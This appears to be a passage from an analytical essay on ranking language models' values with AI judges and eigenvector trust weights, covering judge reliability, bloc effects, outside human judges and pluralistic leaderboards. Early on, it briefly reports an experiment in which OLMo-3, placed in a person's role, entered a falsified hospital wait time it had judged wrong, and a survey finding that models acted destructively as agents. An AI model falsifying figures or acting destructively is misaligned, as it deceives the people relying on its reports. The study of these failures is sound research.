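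The closest test of the premise concerns general helpfulness. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2025) ranked 15 models by how favorably GPT-4o judged their answers, and again by how often they agreed with GPT-4o about other models' answers. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.84 on one set of prompts and 0.97 on another. These figures exclude more than half of the answer pairs, because GPT-4o changed its verdict on them when the order of the answers was switched. With those pairs included, the correlations were 0.74 and 0.79.

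Since GPT-4o set the standard for both rankings, a model whose judgments resembled GPT-4o's would do well on both. Other results from Liu and colleagues avoid this problem by using human standards. Across 23 models, agreement with human annotators correlated at 0.81 with position on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on models' answers. But those models ranged from Gemini 2.0 Flash to one with 2 billion parameters, and a more able model will tend to be better at both judging and answering. Among the 12 highest-ranked models, the published scores give a correlation of only about 0.36. Any correlation shrinks when the models are closer in ability, but the models in a pool of leading systems are also close in ability.

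A model can also judge correctly what someone should do and then fail to do it in that person's place. In *Principled Under Pressure*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) asked models which option a person in a scenario should choose, then separately put each model in that person's place. In one scenario, a hospital will get a bonus that saves Dana's job if Dana reports an average emergency-room wait below 30 minutes. The true average is 38. OLMo-3 7B judged that Dana should report 38, but when it played Dana it entered 29 in 20 of 32 runs. It took the action it had judged to be wrong in about a fifth of the scenarios that passed the screening. Llama 3.1 8B showed a similar gap, but the test detected no gap in three other models. One of those three, Tulu 3, started from the same base weights as Llama 3.1 8B but had different later training.

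A developer's training can therefore change how a model behaves without changing its judgment. An eigenvector rule would give OLMo-3 less weight because of its conduct, even where its judgment was sound. The experiment probably overstates the gap between judgment and conduct for EigenBench's purposes, because the models reasoned before judging but had to act by replying with a single letter. Reblitz-Richardson found that reasoning first reduced the violations. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same kind of mismatch in larger tests, where models that did well on moral-judgment benchmarks acted destructively as agents.

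A better test of the premise would vary a model's values while keeping its ability the same. Chang and colleagues' pool is suitable because it includes three versions of Llama 3.1 8B: the ordinary model, one prompted to follow a constitution about being loving, and one fine-tuned on that constitution. These versions scored 1426, 1579 and 1573, so the prompt alone made the model's verdicts count 2.4 times as much. If the premise is right, the prompted and fine-tuned versions should agree better with people about which answers are loving. Chang and colleagues used the pool to check whether the training had worked and did not compare the versions as judges.

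### Weighted votes against equal votes

Even if the premise is true, weighting by score might not improve a ranking. To find out, an evaluator could apply both rules to the same verdicts and check which result is closer to a ranking by people outside the pool. The evaluator could also produce a third ranking with the eigenvector weights shuffled among the judges. If it came as close as the unshuffled version, it wouldn't matter which judges got the extra weight.

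No published study seems to have made this comparison for values. EigenBench's test on GPQA can't show whether weighting helps, because its weights were nearly equal. The closest evidence comes from the judge-aware model of Xu and colleagues. When ten AI judges ranked models from Chatbot Arena, their ranking correlated with the human one at 0.996 with weighting and 0.970 without it. Weighting moved GPT-4 from third place to first, its place in the human ranking, but its lead over Claude-v1 was only 0.003 points, and each score had a margin of error of about 0.21.

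In another test, with six weak judges and two strong ones, weighting raised the correlation with a reference ranking from 0.83 to 0.92. The reference came from the same weighted model fitted to all the data, which favours the weighted result. In both tests, a judge's weight depended on how closely its verdicts followed the shared ranking, not on the quality of its own answers. The results therefore support giving judges unequal weights, but not EigenBench's way of setting them.

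Other work also finds that judges differ in quality. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), the weakest of eight judges changed 32% of its verdicts when the order of the answers changed, compared with 12% to 15% for the strongest family. For six of the nine judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, removing that judge alone made the panel slightly more accurate. But *AGORA* (2026), a method for combining AI judges' scores, gives each judge a separate weight on each dimension of quality because a judge's reliability varies sharply from one dimension to another. An eigenvector score gives a judge the same weight on every dimension, even if the judge is good at spotting insincere concern but bad at foreseeing harm to third parties.

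In many pools, the choice between weighted and equal votes makes little difference. In the run with eight models, the standard deviation of the weights was 22% of the average weight, so switching to equal votes can change a model's score by at most 0.22 times the standard deviation of the shares the judges give it. If those shares average 0.125 with a standard deviation of 0.025, the change is at most 8 Elo points. A change of that size could reorder Kimi K2, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4, which scored 1493, 1489 and 1484, but it couldn't move the last model to the top.

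### Two blocs

The choice matters much more if the pool is divided. Suppose the judges in bloc 1 give 5% of their trust to bloc 2 and keep the rest within their own bloc, while those in bloc 2 give 10% to bloc 1. The eigenvector weights w₁ and w₂ stay the same from round to round only if equal amounts pass in each direction:

0.05 w₁ = 0.10 w₂.

Bloc 1 therefore has two thirds of the weight and bloc 2 has one third. The number of models in each bloc doesn't appear in the equation. If bloc 1 has two members and bloc 2 has eight, and each bloc divides its score equally among its members, the results are:

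| | Bloc 1 (two models) | Bloc 2 (eight models) |
|---|---|---|
| Total score, equal votes | 27% | 73% |
| Total score, eigenvector | 67% | 33% |
| Elo of each model, equal votes | 1552 | 1484 |
| Elo of each model, eigenvector | 1709 | 1348 |

In the rotating judgeship, the less a bloc trusts outsiders, the larger its share of rounds as judge. A judge from bloc 1 hands over to bloc 2 once in 20 rounds on average, and a judge from bloc 2 hands over to bloc 1 once in 10, so bloc 1 holds the position twice as long each time and has 67% of the rounds overall. If bloc 1 cut the trust it gives bloc 2 from 5% to 1%, its share would rise to 91%. If bloc 2 instead raised the trust it gives bloc 1 from 10% to 20%, bloc 1's share would rise to 80%.

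In general, if bloc 1 gives away a share e₁ of its trust and bloc 2 gives away e₂, then

w₁ = e₂ / (e₁ + e₂).

A high e₂ is some evidence in bloc 1's favour, because it comes from judges outside the bloc. A low e₁ might mean that bloc 1 has high standards, or that it likes only answers that resemble its own. The formula treats the two the same way.

The strongest argument for weighting uses the same formula. Suppose two of ten judges are unusually perceptive, and the other eight recognise this and give them 60% of their trust. If the two perceptive judges give 20% of their own trust to the other eight, the two hold 75% of the weight, compared with 20% under equal votes. Aaronson hopes for something like this in a society that mistreats a minority. If a few tolerant members of the majority are widely respected, the eigenvector would give their views extra weight before most people shared them.

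In EigenBench, the small bloc would have to be extremely partial to win, because each model gets its own share of trust and a bloc with more members tends to attract more. If there are no ties, the shares of 5% and 10% mean that bloc 1's judges prefer their own side's answer in about 99% of comparisons with the other side, while bloc 2's judges do so in 69%.

If both sides are equally partial, weighting favours the larger one. Aaronson describes a society in which 98% of people are nice to each other and cruel to the other 2%, who respond in the same way. By his measure, the majority is almost perfectly good and the minority almost perfectly evil. In a pool of 100 models divided this way, where every judge prefers its own side's answers 99% of the time, the two minority models would get 1.4% of the total score under equal votes and 0.06% under the eigenvector rule.

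The computer scientist Luca Trevisan commented on the post that the measure can't distinguish between a crime syndicate that people hate for its crimes and an ethnic minority of the same size that they hate for being different. Aaronson suggested penalising only those who defect first without good reason to think the other person immoral. EigenBench can't use this fix because AI judges' verdicts have no first move. Barring judges from assessing their own bloc wouldn't help either. With only two blocs, each would have to give all its trust to the other, so each would get half of the total whatever its judges' verdicts were.

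### When the whole pool has the same fault

Suppose nine of ten models mistake flattery for kindness. Each gives the tenth, which is frank and kind, 4% of its trust, and the tenth gives itself 50%. The frank model gets 8.6% of the total under equal votes and 7.4% under the eigenvector rule, both below the average of 10%. Weighting makes the result slightly worse, but equal votes don't correct the error either. Aaronson accepts a similar limit for eigendemocracy. He says it will produce evil results if the public regards people with evil beliefs as experts, and that ordinary democracy has the same problem.

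Adding more models of the same kind wouldn't help much. With the average correlation found in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 2.56 independent ones. The flatterers' agreement could also be falsely reassuring. *Agents-as-Peers* found an average correlation of 0.61 between two judges' scores, but warns that agreement shows reliability, not validity, because the judges may share preferences or errors.

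### Giving people part of the vote

Outside judges can bring in a standard that the pool lacks. If they hold a share p of the total weight, and h is the row of trust they give to the models, the scores solve

t = (1 − p) tT + p h.

This is PageRank's damping, except that the outside judges replace the lottery that sometimes picks the next judge.

A small p can have a large effect on a divided pool. Suppose the outside judges see no difference between the ten models in the two blocs, so that they give bloc 1 20% of their trust:

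| Weight of outside judges (p) | Bloc 1's share of the total |
|---|---|
| 0% | 67% |
| 15% | 41% |
| 30% | 32% |
| 50% | 26% |

With 15% of the weight, the outside judges move the split more than halfway from the models' answer to their own. The judgeship rarely passes between the blocs by itself, so the occasional outside appointment often determines which bloc holds it next.

Chang and colleagues ran a test with six models and two people. When the people had no weight, the scores generally fell between those the two people would have given. The models' consensus was therefore a rough compromise between these two people, though two others might both fall on the same side of it. Giving weight to one person moved the scores in the opposite direction from giving it to the other, so the choice of person also matters. When one person had all the weight, the result was that person's ranking.

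This method preserves anonymity among the candidates if h contains only blinded verdicts on their answers. But it no longer treats the judges equally, because a model's weight depends on how others judge it, while a person's weight stays the same however poor their judgment is.

No axiom determines p or h, so the evaluator has to choose them. A developer could bias the ranking by choosing staff who share its reading of the constitution. Drawing the outside judges at random from the people the models will affect would be easier to defend. The evaluator should also choose p before seeing the results, or publish the scores for a range of values, as Chang and colleagues did. A model's rank is more credible if it stays the same across that range.

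### One consensus or several?

If the outside judges disagree with each other, averaging their judgments into a single h may produce a view that none of them holds. The same is true of any consensus score. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* illustrates this with six models, a to f. In one population, 60% of users rank them a, b, c, d, e, f and 40% rank them in reverse. In another, users have ten different rankings, but for every pair of models, the percentage who prefer each one is the same as in the first population. A Bradley–Terry fit is therefore identical for both populations and ranks the models from a to f. The top three include every user's favourite in the second population, but in the first they are the three models that 40% of users like least.

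The paper's fairness condition is called *local stability*. A list of k models is locally stable if, for every model left out, at most 1/k of users prefer it to every model on the list. In the first population, the list a, b, c fails because 40% of users, more than a third, prefer f to all three. The list a, b, f passes. A full ranking is locally stable if its top k models pass for every k.

Checking this directly would require every user's complete ranking, but leaderboards collect only a few comparisons from each person. The proposed method therefore fills the list in rounds, starting with about half of the places. It then uses comparisons from a sample of users to estimate which users these choices serve badly, and the next round chooses models for those users. Each round leaves at most about a quarter of the remaining users unsatisfied. The number of comparisons per user grows roughly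 in proportion to k.

The proven guarantee is weak. For a list of k models, at most about 16/k of users will prefer any given excluded model to the whole list, which rules nothing out when the list has 16 or fewer models. For full rankings, the best version of the guarantee is four times looser. The method did much better in simulations. One used votes from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) to rank 20 models in each of the 20 largest prompt categories, then simulated users whose rankings varied around those 20 rankings.

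When the simulated users' rankings stayed close to their category's ranking, the Bradley–Terry leaderboard failed the condition for the top four and the top five. With moderate variation it failed only for the top five, and with wide variation it always passed, because no large group wanted the same excluded model. The new method and a simpler version that adds one model at a time passed in every case. But the simulation gives each user one fixed ranking tied to a category, whereas a real person may want help with both code and poetry at different times.

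Local stability would also change the result for the two blocs. The eigenvector rule puts both of bloc 1's models at the top. If bloc 2's judges agree on a favourite of their own, 80% of the judges prefer it to both of those models. The condition allows at most half to do so, so that favourite would have to be in the top two. Bloc 1's two judges make up 20% of the pool, so the condition would entitle them to a place only in lists longer than five.

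The case for representing both sides is strongest when a constitution leaves a question open. If some people think kindness requires frankness and others think it requires comfort, collecting more verdicts won't make them agree, and a user may want to know which model is best under their own interpretation. EigenBench estimates each judge's view of every model before combining these views, so an evaluator could group similar judges and publish a ranking for each group.

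However, a developer choosing one model to serve everyone needs a single answer, and some disagreements are mistakes. If the constitution says that kindness excludes flattery, judges that reward flattery aren't entitled to a place for their favourite, but local stability would give them one if there were enough of them. The size of a group also means less when the voters are AI models. If 40% of users want a different kind of model, the developer has a reason to offer them one, but 40% of the judges in a pool may want one only because one developer released many models that year. The fairness condition therefore makes more sense with people as the voters, even if AI judges help to predict what those people would prefer.
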